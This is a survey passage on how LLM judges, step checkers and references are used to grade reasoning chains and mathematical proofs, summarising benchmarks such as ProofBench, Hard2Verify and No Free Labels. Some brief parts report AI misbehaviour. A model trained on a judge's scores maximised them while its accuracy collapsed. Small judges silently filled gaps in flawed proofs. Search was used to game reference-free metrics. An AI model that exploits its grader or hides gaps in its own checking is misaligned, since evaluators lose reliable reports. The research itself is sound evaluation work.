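Judges now also check the actions of AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), the agent proposes several next actions and a judge compares them. With nine proposals instead of one, the agent's success rate rose by 7 percentage points to 55.7% on TauBench and by 4.5 points to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench. These gains show that the judge's preferences were useful, but they don't measure how often it was right about a single action.

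### Three sources of step labels

A step checker learns from labelled steps. Once trained, it scores a chain without a reference, but what it measures depends on where its labels came from.

The most direct source of step labels is people who mark each step as correct or incorrect. The best-known collection is PRM800K, which contains labelled steps from solutions to mathematics problems. Such labels are expensive because the annotators need to be good at mathematics.

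A cheaper method labels each step with an estimate of its value, the kind of utility that needs only the correct final answer. If a language model continues the chain K times from step i, then

label of step i = (continuations that reach the correct answer) / K

The label measures how useful the step is to the model that continues from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong model continues chain D after "10% of 60 is 8". It corrects the mistake and reaches 54 in 7 of 10 attempts, so the invalid step gets a label of 0.7. A weak model continues chain B after its first line but often multiplies 80 by 67.5% incorrectly. It reaches 54 in only 2 of 10 attempts, so the valid step gets 0.2. If the two models swapped places, the labels might be reversed, even though the steps were the same.

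Some methods label a step as good if any continuation from it succeeds, which is more lenient towards invalid steps. If a model recovers from a mistake one time in five, the chance that at least one of ten continuations succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Pandit and colleagues argue that process reward models measure whether a step could lead to a correct answer, not whether the step itself is correct. This criticism applies more to checkers trained on continuations than to those trained on human labels. Continuations also can't be used to label the steps of a proof, because a proof has no short final answer to match.

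The third source is comparison with a reference chain. In *SPARE* (AAAI-26), Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych give a language model the problem, a reference chain and the chain to be labelled. For each step, the model lists the relevant parts of the problem, the reference chain and the chain's other steps, then explains whether the step is correct and labels it. One step may correspond to several reference steps, so the two chains can divide the reasoning differently. The model can also judge a step from the problem or the chain's other steps, so a valid step that takes a different route from the reference need not be labelled incorrect. Rizvi and colleagues did not test such routes separately.

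They compared these labels with their own manual labels and with labels from continuations. Both automatic methods were right about 87% of the time on GSM8K and 76% on the harder MATH problems, but they made different mistakes. Among steps that matched a single reference step, continuations gave a positive label to 67% of the correct ones, while comparison with the reference did so for 84%. Among steps that had to be compared with several others, the figures were 51% and 81%. Continuations identified more of the incorrect steps in both groups (85% against 70%, and 87% against 67%).

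The low figures for correct steps would make sense if the continuing model often failed to finish a valid solution. However, the sample had only 86 problems in total, and a different cut-off would have changed the balance between the two kinds of error.

Comparison with a reference also used less than half as many tokens as continuations. But human labels still appear to produce much better checkers. The table shows results on ProcessBench, where a checker must find the first error in a flawed chain or recognise that a chain has none. The score is balanced F1 over the two kinds of chain, as a percentage.

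| Checker | Source of labels | Training samples | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | continuations | 440,000 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| SPARE-Qwen2.5-3B | reference chains | 40,500 | 27.1 | 19.6 | 23.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | people | 250,000 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |

These checkers differ in their underlying models as well as their labels. The third checker's model specialises in mathematics and is more than twice the size of the second's. Even this checker found the first error in only 30% of the flawed Omni-MATH chains, though it cleared 86% of the sound ones.

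### How well models find wrong steps

In ProcessBench, the task is only to find the first error. PRMBench has labels for every step, but a language model inserted the errors into correct solutions. Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify with labels for every step and only naturally occurring errors. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote its 200 solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps with the help of the official solutions. They marked 42% of the steps incorrect, including those that depended on an earlier mistake.

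The table shows some of the results from October 2025, as balanced F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Type | Every step | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | judge | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | judge | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | judge | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | judge | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| UniversalPRM-7B | step checker | 60.3 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | step checker | 35.5 | 37.3 |
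| GPT-4.1 | judge | 24.7 | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | judge | 18.4 | 2.5 |

Success on easier tests did not carry over to this one. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on the same task here, and Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. All of these models have successors, so the table is better evidence of the gap between strong and weak evaluators than of what the best judges can do now.

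The weak judges failed by accepting almost everything, as direct judges did with the urology explanations. GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy and balanced F1 together imply that it passed about 98% of the correct steps and caught about 14% of the incorrect ones. Pandit and colleagues give two examples of incorrect steps that another judge, Seed-OSS-36B, passed. In one, a solution proved a claim for a single input and then used it for all inputs. In the other, a proof by cases left out a case.

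Some judges were better at finding the first error when asked to label every step instead of giving only the number of the first wrong step. GPT-5's score rose from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8, but several weaker models got worse.

Newer step checkers write out an analysis before they label a step, which makes them more like judges. *GPRM* (2026), from November, describes a checker that also reads later steps. It checks whether the step is correct in itself, whether it serves the problem and whether later steps use it properly. This could help with chain B, whose first line makes more sense once the second line uses it. But the checker needs a complete chain, so a model has to write the rest of the solution before it can test a possible next step.

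Most of this work concerns mathematics. *PRO-Step* (2026) points out that when a model looks up documents as it reasons, a checker must test both each step's logic and whether the retrieved passages support it. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, had already labelled steps this way for general-knowledge questions. The evaluators they tested had particular trouble with logical correctness and contradictions. *LSR-Ben* (2026) is a step-level test for logic and science that gives a reason for each error.

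### Grading whole proofs

A proof is usually judged on whether the whole argument is valid. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested how well six models could judge this, using two frontier models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four smaller open models from the GPT-OSS and Qwen3.5 families. Language models had written the proofs for olympiad-level problems from three collections, and human experts had graded them. Where the experts marked out of 7, only a 7 counted as correct. The six models saw the problem and the proof, but no reference proof or marking scheme.

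The judges' balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Naik and colleagues also ran each judge three times on the same proof. The smaller models gave three identical verdicts less often than the frontier models, by up to 25 percentage points.

Most of the accuracy gap between the small and frontier models came from false acceptances. The small models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often, but rejected correct ones only 1.1 points more often. Sometimes a small model repeated the flawed argument and approved it. In other cases it filled a gap in the proof with its own argument without reporting the gap.

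The prompt mattered as much as the model. A strict prompt that required step-by-step checking lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points because the model rejected many correct proofs. Naik and colleagues suggest that a judge working one step at a time may miss how a later part of the proof resolves an apparent problem.

They then looked for better prompts. Using the reference proof and marking scheme, GPT-5 Mini described the error in each of 140 flawed proofs. A coding agent, Claude Code, used these descriptions to write and refine prompts for GPT-OSS-120B. With 12 prompts combined, GPT-OSS-120B found 137 of the 140 errors, compared with 108 for the strictest single prompt. One prompt made use of the judge's tendency to fill gaps by telling it to repair the proof and to reject it if it needed repairs.

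Prompts tuned to find errors also reject sound proofs, in one case 37% of them. The researchers' final method therefore combined 12 calls to the judge, five with a general prompt and seven with specialised ones, and accepted a proof if the judge approved it in at least eight. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on ProofBench from 75.5% to 85.2% and its consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%. Repeating one prompt 12 times worked less well, because the judge tended to make the same mistakes each time.

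Reference proofs helped to shape the prompts, as they shaped AutoRace's criteria, but the judge does not use one when it grades. The improvement also carried over to two collections that played no part in the search, so the prompts had not merely adapted to the proofs used to develop them. (With a reference solution in view, cheap judges matched frontier ones even without such prompts, according to *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026).)

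A judge with 86% accuracy may still accept more flawed proofs than valid ones if valid proofs are rare. On one of the collections, the improved GPT-OSS-120B accepted 14% of the flawed proofs and rejected 14% of the valid ones. If only one proof in ten is valid, it would accept 86 valid and 126 flawed proofs out of 1,000, so 59% of the accepted proofs would be flawed. GPT-5.2 accepted only 5% of the flawed proofs.

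### The case against reference-free scores

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that researchers should not use reference-free scores to measure progress on a task, even when they have no references. (Roth went on to co-write SocREval a year later.) Their argument starts from what a text-generating model does. For an input x, such as a German sentence, it scores possible outputs y and searches for the one with the highest score. A reference-free metric M also scores y given x. Adding a search turns the metric into a generating model:

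best output = the y with the highest M(x, y)

The metric's own model gets the best possible score by definition, so other models can raise their scores by searching for outputs that the metric scores highly. Models that resemble the metric's own model have an advantage. A model that is better than the metric's own model loses points wherever its output differs, even when the difference is an improvement. A reference-based metric avoids this equivalence because it also depends on a reference that the model being tested has no access to.

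Deutsch and colleagues tested the argument on two translation metrics and one summarization metric. Simple searches found outputs that scored higher than those of every existing system, often by a large margin. One German sentence means that a man isn't ill but has quite a hangover. The German word for "hangover" also means "tomcat", and the search produced "he has only one powerful cat". This mistranslation scored −0.4, better than the correct human translation at −1.6.

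They also used the outputs that each metric scored highest as references. Systems whose outputs were more similar to these references got higher scores from the metric, with average correlations between 0.88 and 0.95. Two of the three metrics scored many systems above the human-written texts.

The evidence has limits, and Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge some of them. It covers only translation and summaries, and they judged the quality of the optimised outputs with reference-based metrics, not human readers. They also discuss an earlier study by Agrawal and colleagues, which examined one of the same metrics and found no sign that its bias towards similar outputs distorted its ranking of systems.

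Part of Deutsch and colleagues' argument doesn't apply to reasoning. They treat human-like text as the goal of text generation, so they consider a metric to be failing if it prefers machine output to human output. The goal of a reasoning chain is to be valid, so a judge should prefer a valid machine proof to a human proof with a gap.

The claim that a metric penalises models better than the one it uses also assumes that an evaluator can only recognise solutions it could produce. Checking can be much easier than solving. Confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, but finding the factors of 8,051 takes a search. The metric's "best output" always exists in theory, but finding it may be as hard as solving the problem. The small judges in the study by Naik and colleagues came fairly close to frontier models at checking proofs, although they are much weaker at writing them.

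Pandit and colleagues offer more direct support, but it is weaker than it looks. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each labelled the steps of their own solutions as correct or incorrect. On most problems, a model labelled a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. But a judge that approved every step would make the two shares equal, since if 6 of 10 steps are correct, 6 of its labels are too. To do better, a judge only has to flag more wrong steps than correct ones. The study also found that judges better at solving hard problems tended to be better at finding errors, so some ability to solve them may be necessary.

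A model may still favour its own reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions but 85% of those in GPT-5's. It also caught the smallest share of errors in its own solutions. But GPT-5 also caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions, so those errors may have been harder to spot.

This shared weakness is a reason to use a judge from a different model family, especially when developers have already trained a model on a judge's scores. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) calls it circular to evaluate that model with the same family of judge. A model can also exploit a judge that has a reference. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on scores from a judge that saw reference solutions, and the scores reached their maximum while the model's accuracy collapsed.

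### Proof checkers

A formal proof checker also works without a reference solution, and a model can optimise against it directly. This is harmless as long as the checker has no bugs, because only a valid proof of the stated theorem gets full marks.

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in Lean, and a program called the kernel checks every inference against fixed rules. The kernel doesn't compare the proof with a reference, so it accepts any valid proof. For the coat problem, the theorem might be that 80 × (1 − 0.25) × (1 − 0.10) equals 54. Both A and B could be turned into proofs that the kernel accepts. A proof based on D would fail at the step "10% of 60 is 8".

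Checking without a reference makes it possible to check solutions to problems that nobody has solved before. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. No earlier proof existed, so there was no reference chain to compare it with.

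The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) The certification rests on four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier for proofs of this kind:

- The formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis correctly.
- The code compiles without errors.
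- The theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
- The proof is valid according to several independent checkers.

Sutherland (2026) recorded some of these checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 modules of the proof compiled, and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no extra assumptions. Independent kernels also accepted the proof, which guards against a bug in any one kernel.

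None of these checks required a person to follow the argument. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) noted on 22 November that nobody had yet understood the proof. A proof checker tests validity very reliably, but it does not show which steps are redundant or why the argument works.

A proof checker also cannot verify that the formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose someone formalises the coat problem but misreads the coupon, and asks for the value of 80 − 0.25 × 80 − 0.10 × 80. Lean would accept chain C's answer of 52 and reject 54. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib and experts had vetted it, so Alpöge could not have adapted it to suit the proof. Few problems have a formal statement that others have examined so carefully.

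Most reasoning is not written in a formal language. A program can try to translate it, but Naik and colleagues note that current techniques still struggle with the range and ambiguity of ordinary mathematical writing. The translator can fill a gap in the argument, so that Lean accepts a proof the original chain did not give, or fail to express a valid step, so that Lean rejects a sound chain. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* predicts that people and models will keep grading most proofs in natural language until formal methods cover much more of research mathematics. Reasoning outside mathematics often cannot be formalised, because no agreed axioms settle questions such as whether the boy in the urology case needs a yearly ultrasound.

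## What a judge gains from seeing a reference

Where no proof checker applies, a judge may still do better with a reference than without one. Researchers measure the difference by having the same judge score the same chains several times, changing what it sees each time. A reference helps most on problems the judge could not solve alone and on weak chains it would otherwise overrate.

### Scoring proofs with four kinds of context

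Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025). They built ProofBench, which Naik and colleagues later used to test judges without a reference. It has 145 problems from six competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) each wrote one proof per problem, and experts marked the 435 proofs from 0 to 7.

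Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem from the official solution. For example, one problem is to prove that a certain polynomial has a non-real root. Its scheme gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for a counting argument, 2 for deducing that a related polynomial has two consecutive zero coefficients, and 2 for proving that such a polynomial cannot have only distinct real roots. A proof that stops after the counting argument gets at most 3 points. The experts also used these schemes, but as a guide to the expected solution, so they could give full credit to another valid approach.

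Six judges then marked the proofs under four conditions. The table shows the mean absolute error in points.

| Judge | Problem only | With solution | With marking scheme | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.680 | 1.330 | 1.069 | 0.964 |
| GPT-5 | 1.708 | 1.400 | 1.018 | 1.055 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.107 | 1.910 | 1.142 | 1.342 |
| o4-mini | 1.914 | 1.504 | 1.234 | 1.367 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.842 | 2.736 | 1.298 | 1.357 |
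| GPT-4o | 3.001 | 2.371 | 1.827 | 2.197 |

The marking scheme reduced every judge's error more than the solution did. The contrast was sharpest for DeepSeek-R1, whose error barely fell with the solution but fell by more than half with the scheme. Only o3 had its lowest error when given both.

With both references, o3 came within one point of the experts' mark on 76.5% of the proofs, compared with 49.5% when it saw only the problem. When two experts independently marked the same proof, their marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. Ma and colleagues also ran o3 five times with both references and took the median mark, a method they call ProofGrader. This lowered the error slightly further, to 0.926.

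### Weak chains get inflated marks

Without a reference, all six judges gave higher marks than the experts on average, by 0.9 points for o3 and 2.6 for GPT-4o. The excess was largest on bad proofs. Where the experts gave 0 to 2 points, o3 gave 1.7 too many on average. On proofs that earned 5 to 7 points, o3 gave 0.8 points less without the references than with them. Its marks therefore bunched towards the middle of the scale. Ma and colleagues' explanation is that it is hard to judge how far a proof has progressed without knowing where it needs to go.

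In 16 of the 20 proofs on which o3's marks with and without the references differed most, a sophisticated presentation hid a fundamental logical error. One proof, for a problem from the 2022 Putnam competition, relied on an inequality that fails for some of the numbers the problem allows. o3 detected this error and gave the proof 1 point when it had the references, but rated the proof essentially correct and gave it 7 when it didn't.

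The inflation is even more harmful when most of the work is bad. Ma and colleagues repeated the test on proofs that two small models wrote for 36 problems. About 70% of these proofs earned zero. The mean absolute error for o3 was 1.76 when it saw only the problem and 0.49 when it also saw both references. The average expert mark was about 0.85, so giving every proof zero would have produced an error of about 0.85, roughly half that of o3 without a reference.

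The same inflation appears in medicine. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models*, introduced MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 medical questions for which experts wrote out the necessary reasoning steps. One question concerns a stroke patient who develops a fever and cough after a week in hospital. The reference chain has three steps:

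- The fever and blood results suggest a bacterial infection.
- The timing and the chest X-ray suggest pneumonia caught in hospital.
- The most common cause in such patients is *Staphylococcus aureus*.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, checks whether the model's explanation supports each step, and the score is the share of steps it finds supported. Llama-3.3-70B covered the first two steps but named the wrong bacterium, so it scored 2/3.

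Zhou and colleagues compared a judge that saw a reference chain with one that didn't. The judge without a reference estimated how many steps the question needed, then how many of them the explanation covered. Human experts gave twelve models average scores between 0.45 and 0.76. The averages were between 0.48 and 0.77 from the judge with the reference, and between 0.82 and 0.91 from the judge without it. On individual explanations, the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' ranged across the models from 0.68 to 0.87 with the reference and from 0.01 to 0.27 without it.

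Those correlations exaggerate the benefit of a reference. The human experts also scored each explanation by looking for the same written steps, so the judge with the reference was repeating their task, while the other judge had to make up its own list. The experiment shows that GPT-4o-mini can find the listed steps about as well as an expert, but it is weaker evidence about whether either of them judged the medicine correctly.

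### Problems the judge cannot solve

A reference should help a judge most on problems the judge cannot solve, because on the others it can compare the chain with its own solution. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels*. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked solutions, and the researchers added 40 questions on mathematics and reasoning. Six models answered all 200, and experts labelled the responses correct or incorrect. Five of the six models then served as judges, so the researchers knew which questions each judge had answered correctly itself.

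Each judge worked with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, or with a reference written by a person. The table shows the five judges' average Cohen's kappa when they marked one response at a time. Kappa measures agreement with the experts, corrected for chance. It is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Questions | No reference | Judge's own answer | Human reference |
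|---|---|---|---|
| Judge had answered correctly | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Judge had answered incorrectly | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

Without a reference solution, the judges were little better than chance on questions they had got wrong. Once they had a correct solution, they did as well on these questions as on the ones they had got right (last column), so the questions are unlikely to have been simply harder to mark. Writing their own solution first did not help, because on these questions it was usually wrong. SocREval also has the judge write its own solution first, so it has the same weakness.

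The proof experiment shows a similar pattern. On problems where o3's own proof earned 2 points or less, o3 overrated proofs by 1.4 points on average when judging without a reference. The judges in *No Free Labels*, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and a current model could answer many of the finance questions. But a stronger judge will probably have the same trouble on problems that are too hard for it, and developers often want to test new models on such problems.

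Krumdick and colleagues also asked what makes a reference useful. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, they gave the judges several kinds of reference:

| Reference | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and checked by a person | 0.61 |
| Solution to a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Human reference altered to contain an error | 0.21 |

A correct reference from a model was nearly as good as one from a person, so developers can save money by having experts check references instead of writing them. But the check is essential, since Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4 solutions supplied with their mathematics and reasoning questions had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

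A reference with an error was much worse than no reference, because the judges rejected correct responses that disagreed with it. They still passed some correct responses, mostly because they mistakenly thought the response and the reference agreed, though occasionally a judge noticed the error and overruled the reference.

A correct reference also made the judges less lenient towards their own answers, but it doesn't always remove this bias. On ProofBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro had both the solution and the marking scheme but still gave its own proofs 1.42 points too many on average. By comparison, it marked o3's proofs almost exactly as high as the experts did.

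### Cheap judges with a reference

If a reference spares the judge from solving the problem, a cheap judge might do as well as an expensive one. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* tests this on 200 proofs of olympiad-style problems. Each judge received the problem, a correct proof and a general guide to the marking scale, but no marking scheme specific to the problem. A proof passed if it got at least 6 points out of 7.

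| Judge | Pass/fail agreement with experts | Kappa | Cost for 200 proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 0.716 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.664 | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.680 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0% | 0.655 | $7.07 |
| Failing every proof | 71.5% | 0 | none |

The last row shows how much of the agreement is due to most of the proofs being bad. Even so, the two cheap judges at the top of the table did no worse than the two frontier models. It is unclear which of the four is best, because the figure for GPT-OSS-120B is the highest of four runs that averaged 85.1%, while DeepSeek's four runs averaged 88.1%. A third cheap judge, Gemma-4-31B, was measurably worse than the frontier models, at 79.5%.

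Judges with similar agreement rates can also make different errors. On a larger set of 1,000 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B accepted about 18% of the failing proofs and rejected 11% of the passing ones, while DeepSeek accepted about 10% and rejected about 19%. When a proof had to pass all three cheap judges, they accepted only 7% of the failing proofs but rejected 22% of the passing ones. Most of the failing proofs that got through had an expert mark of 4 or 5. The judges could not give these marks, because their instructions allowed only 0, 1, 6 or 7.

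Every judge in the study had a reference, so the evidence that the reference closed the gap between smaller judges and frontier models comes from a comparison with Naik and colleagues, whose smaller judges had no reference and trailed the frontier models. But the two studies used different proofs, prompts and pass marks. In ProofBench, DeepSeek-R1's error was 1.16 points larger than o3's when the judges had only the problem, 1.41 points larger when they also had the solution, and 0.39 points larger when they had the solution and marking scheme. A solution may be enough for a cheap judge to decide whether a proof passes but not to give it the right mark.

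In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), Lin had two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, mark answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. The models saw the official answers and marking criteria where these existed, and each marked at three levels of reasoning effort. More effort changed the average mark by at most 0.6% of full marks, and stronger models from the same two families gave nearly the same marks.

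The judge must still be capable enough to use the reference. Llama-3.1-70B overrated the ProofBench proofs by about 3 points whether it had the solution, the marking scheme or both. In the medical study, where every judge had the expert steps, three small Llama models gave a set of explanations average scores of 0.70 to 0.89, while larger judges gave the same explanations 0.52 to 0.55. The small models apparently marked missing steps as present.

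### Marking scheme or official answer

Lin also tested which part of the reference matters. For 12 of the examination questions, the six judges marked the same answers again, first without the detailed criteria and then without the official answer as well. Lin measured agreement between the judges with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in the marks that comes from differences between the answers rather than between the judges. At 1, the choice of judge makes no difference to the marks.

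| What the judges saw | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| Official answer and criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria made no measurable difference, but removing the answer too made the judges much less consistent and raised the marks by 7.4% of full marks. The effect depended on whether a judge could work out the answer. On a mathematics question and a civics question that they could solve, the judges still separated good answers from bad ones as well as before. On questions that a judge could check only against the official answer, the spread of marks fell to about a third of what it had been. Reasoning effort also began to matter, and the low-effort judges moved furthest from the original marks.

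No human marked these answers, so the study measures agreement between judges, not accuracy. Six judges given the same wrong official answer might agree just as closely. The examination board published no official answer for 3 of the 12 questions, all writing tasks, so the last two conditions should be equivalent for those questions.

Lin's result seems to contradict the ProofBench experiment, where most of the improvement came from the marking scheme. Much of the difference comes from what the judges had to decide. An official answer to a short examination question usually contains the facts that earn the marks, so the judge can see which ones are missing. Most ProofBench proofs were incomplete, and the average mark was about 3 or lower in every competition. A judge can see from a full solution what a finished proof looks like, but not how many points to give a proof that stops after the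 counting argument.

The two experiments also measured different things. Lin measured how closely six judges agreed with each other, while ProofBench measured how far a judge's marks were from the experts'. If all of Lin's judges had undervalued a half-right answer by the same amount, they would still have agreed just as closely, but the same mistake would have counted as an error in ProofBench.

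Those experts had the same marking schemes as the judges, which gave the schemes a further advantage. Ma and colleagues tested how much this mattered by giving o3 the solution with a different scheme. Its error rose from 0.964 to 1.156 with a new scheme that Gemini wrote from the same instructions, and to 1.196 with one that o3 wrote. Both errors are still lower than the 1.330 for the solution alone, but the new schemes reduced error by less than half as much as the original did. The original scheme therefore helped partly because it showed the judge how these particular experts allocated points.

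The scheme matters less if the judge only has to rank proofs. Ma and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the judge ranks a problem's proofs exactly as the experts do and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. o3's tau was 0.435 with the problem only, 0.481 with the solution and 0.477 with the scheme. The weaker judges ranked proofs better with the scheme than with the solution, but the scheme helped o3 mainly by bringing its marks closer to the experts' scale. This fits the good pass/fail results of cheap judges that saw a solution but no scheme.

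### Strict and flexible instructions

A judge with a marking scheme also needs guidance on how literally to apply it. The coat problem's scheme gives one point for the reduced price of 60 and one for the final 54. Chain B never mentions 60, so a strict judge gives it one point. A flexible judge accepts equivalent steps and gives it two, because its 67.5% accounts for both discounts. Chain D contains both numbers, so a judge that only looks for them gives it two points despite its false arithmetic.

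Ma and colleagues compared the two approaches with three judges and gave each judge both the solution and the scheme. The flexible prompt described the scheme as "advisory guidance, not a script" and instructed the judge to match the steps of a different method to equivalent points. The strict prompt instructed it to follow the scheme. In the table, bias is the average amount by which the judge's mark exceeded the experts' mark.

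| Judge | Error, flexible | Error, strict | Bias, flexible | Bias, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.964 | 1.095 | −0.01 | −0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.342 | 1.231 | +0.63 | +0.32 |
| o4-mini | 1.367 | 1.266 | +0.76 | +0.40 |

Flexible instructions worked better for o3, and strict ones worked better for the other two. Ma and colleagues suggest that a strong judge can reliably recognise equivalent steps, while a weaker one given the same flexibility gives proofs too much credit.

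The bias columns suggest a simpler explanation. Strict instructions lowered all three judges' marks by 0.3 to 0.4 points. This brought Gemini and o4-mini, which had been too generous, closer to the experts' marks, but made o3 too harsh. Strictness didn't make any of them better at telling good proofs from bad ones, and Kendall's tau fell for all three, for example from 0.529 to 0.475 for Gemini. If a judge is too generous but ranks proofs well, lowering its marks afterwards might work better than telling it to be strict.

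The wording of the instructions also affects the comparison between a scheme alone and a scheme with a solution. Judges with only the scheme were told to follow it exactly, but the main prompt for judges with both references was the flexible one. So when o3's error fell from 1.069 to 0.964, the instructions had changed as well as the reference material. With strict instructions in both cases, adding the solution slightly raised o3's error, to 1.095, and it also raised the errors of Gemini and o4-mini. These differences are small compared with the margins of error, but they don't suggest that a solution helps a judge that already has a marking scheme.

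Even with flexible instructions and five runs, a scheme can mislead the judge. Ma and colleagues found that ProofGrader sometimes overrated proofs that were laid out as the scheme suggested but relied on a false central claim. It also underrated some proofs that began with a failed attempt. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 wrote some incorrect equations, started again and produced a valid argument. Human markers grade the final argument in such cases, but ProofGrader also deducted points for the abandoned one.

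### Chains that take another route

None of these studies recorded which chains took a different route from the reference, so none shows how often a judge with a reference rejects a valid alternative. Some provide more indirect evidence than others.

MedThink-Bench shows the least, because both the judge and the human experts looked for the steps in the reference. Both would give a low score to an explanation that reached the right diagnosis by other valid evidence, and this would raise the correlation between their scores. Oddly, MedGemma-27B had the highest reasoning score but answered only 38% of the questions correctly, while o3 had a lower reasoning score but answered 69% correctly. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to partly sound reasoning behind wrong answers and flawed reasoning behind right ones. o3 may also have left out the listed steps more often or taken other routes. The score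 also doesn't penalize false statements, so a long explanation that mentions everything has an advantage.

The finance questions are more informative, because the experts judged whether a response was correct rather than whether it followed the reference. One question asks how a two-year lease with payments of 3,000, 9,000 and 9,000 dollars affects the accounts after nine months. The reference divides the total by two to get 10,500 dollars a year, then takes nine twelfths of that to get 7,875. A response could instead divide the total by 24 to get 875 dollars a month, then multiply by nine. A judge that accepted only responses containing the 10,500 figure would wrongly reject this one. Human references reduced both false rejections and false acceptances overall, so if the judges made such mistakes, they did not outweigh the benefit. But many of these questions have a definite final answer,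 which makes an alternative calculation easy to recognise.

ProofBench is the closest to a real test, because its problems often have several solutions and its experts could credit ones that differ from the reference. Under strict instructions, o3 graded harshly. This is consistent with deducting points from valid alternatives, but o3 could equally have been harsher on everything.

The experts who reviewed early versions of the marking schemes noticed a related problem with partial credit. The schemes usually gave points for steps of the official solution, even when another kind of progress deserved them. For one competition problem, the human organisers based partial credit on the strength of the bound a student proved, by any method, while the AI-written schemes divided the points among the steps of the official proof. A student who proved a weaker bound in another way would earn credit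 from the organisers but might get nothing from a judge that followed the AI-written scheme exactly.

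## Writing references that accept more than one route

To accept more than one route, an examiner can collect several solutions and score each chain against the nearest one, join the solutions into a graph, award points for results whatever method produced them, or tell the judge how to credit work that the marking scheme doesn't mention. Each option accepts some valid chains that a scheme based on one official proof would reject, but none accepts them all.

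### Matching each proof to the nearest solution

Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *REFGRADER*, built a grader around solutions that people had posted on the Art of Problem Solving forum. It works in five steps, each a single call to Gemini 2.5 Pro:

1. Clustering: the model reduces each posted solution to between two and five main steps, groups the solutions that have the same main steps in the same order, and keeps one from each group.
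2. Matching: it extracts the main steps of the proof it has to grade and picks the group that shares the longest opening run of steps with it.
3. Analysis: it breaks the chosen solution into main steps and smaller sub-steps.
4. Marking scheme: it divides 7 points among the main steps and sets deductions for missing sub-steps.
5. Grading: it looks for errors in the proof and for contradictions with the chosen solution, then awards points from the scheme.

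A variant called "approachability" also rates how hard a good contestant would find each main step, and gives more points to the harder ones.

The test data were proofs by a dozen AI models for two 2025 olympiads, which human judges had graded for the website MathArena, and 90 proofs by Gemini 2.5 Pro for IMO Shortlist problems. The table shows the mean absolute error in points out of 7. The last row is the error from giving every proof the average mark.

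| Grader | MathArena | IMO Shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Matched solution, no scheme | 2.27 | 1.58 |
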